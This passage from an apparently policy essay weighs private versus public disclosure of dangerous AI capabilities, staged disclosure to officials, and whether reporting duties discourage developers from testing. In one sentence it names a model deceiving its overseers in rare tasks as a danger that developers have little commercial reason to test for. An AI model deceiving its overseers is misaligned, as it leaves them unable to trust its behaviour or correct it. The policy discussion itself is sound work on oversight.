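O'Brien and colleagues argue that an early private warning can prevent harm if hostile people don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Getting such a model becomes easier over time, because thieves may steal one and the cost of training an equally capable one falls. In the meantime, officials can protect infrastructure or, for example, ask companies that make DNA to screen their orders more strictly.

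*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a model of AI releases and software flaws to support the idea of a head start. In the model, public release leads to a race in which neither side gains lasting protection, while a temporary gap in capability makes society better off. Protection depends on the gap, not on how capable the shared models are. The evidence is fairly weak because a panel of language models estimated the capabilities that the results depend on.

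Confidential reports also avoid the danger, in a decisive race, that a close rival learns how near it is to the leader. They bring no publicity, so a developer has no advertising reason to exaggerate. But without publicity a developer also has one less reason to report at all, so a confidential system is more likely to need a legal duty to report.

The drawback of reporting privately to regulators is that customers, researchers and voters don't learn about the findings, and any response depends on whether officials understand the report and act on it. NHTSA had reports that linked GM's ignition switches to failed airbags but did not open an investigation. If there had been a public report, an outsider might have noticed the agency's mistake.

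AI developers have options between full publication and secrecy. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested giving different bodies different amounts of detail, according to their security clearance or legal role. They thought the structure of a risk model, which describes how a harm could come about, might often be more useful to others and less sensitive than its exact numbers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that a clear, written disclosure procedure could protect private information and raise trust between researchers and developers. The terms of service of many AI products currently forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, so fewer outsiders could reveal flaws that a developer has not disclosed.

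A developer could reasonably publish that it found a dangerous capability, how serious it is and what safeguards it has added, and give the method only to officials and qualified reviewers. People could then notice if a report was missing, and the officials and reviewers could check what the developer reported.

### Whether developers would stop looking

A duty to report test results can lead a firm to avoid testing, and AI developers have room to do this where the law requires a summary of "any" assessment. The workshop participants similarly worried that companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk unless those who report it have some legal protection from liability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* warns that racing and badly designed policy could leave such testing underdeveloped or open to perverse incentives.

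The best reply is that developers have their own reasons to test. A company that wants to sell a model to programmers must find out how well it writes and repairs code, and those tests reveal much of its hacking ability even if no one was testing for danger. Developers also run their models on their own computers, so they have a direct interest in knowing whether the models obey instructions.

Customers may provide another reason. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a hospital or bank can use an AI system in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions afterwards, so it will prefer a developer that can show who checked the system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the result. The paper acknowledges that a developer that pays for the checks gets nothing in return if buyers and insurers don't ask about them.

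Developers' convictions may also affect what they disclose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the founders of the three leading AI companies were each partly motivated by a wish to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Such motives can weaken as a company grows, and outsiders can't observe them.

These commercial reasons for testing apply to some tests much more than others. A developer will measure coding skill and the everyday failures that drive customers away. It has less commercial reason to pay for a long study of whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen, or would deceive its overseers once in a million tasks. Customers are unlikely to notice such dangers before they cause harm, and a bad result could delay a release. A duty to report is most likely to discourage tests for these dangers.

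European law tries to close this gap by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This rules out refusing to test, but it does much less to prevent weak testing, because the science of measuring dangerous capabilities is at an early stage and a regulator may struggle to show that a developer could have tested more thoroughly.
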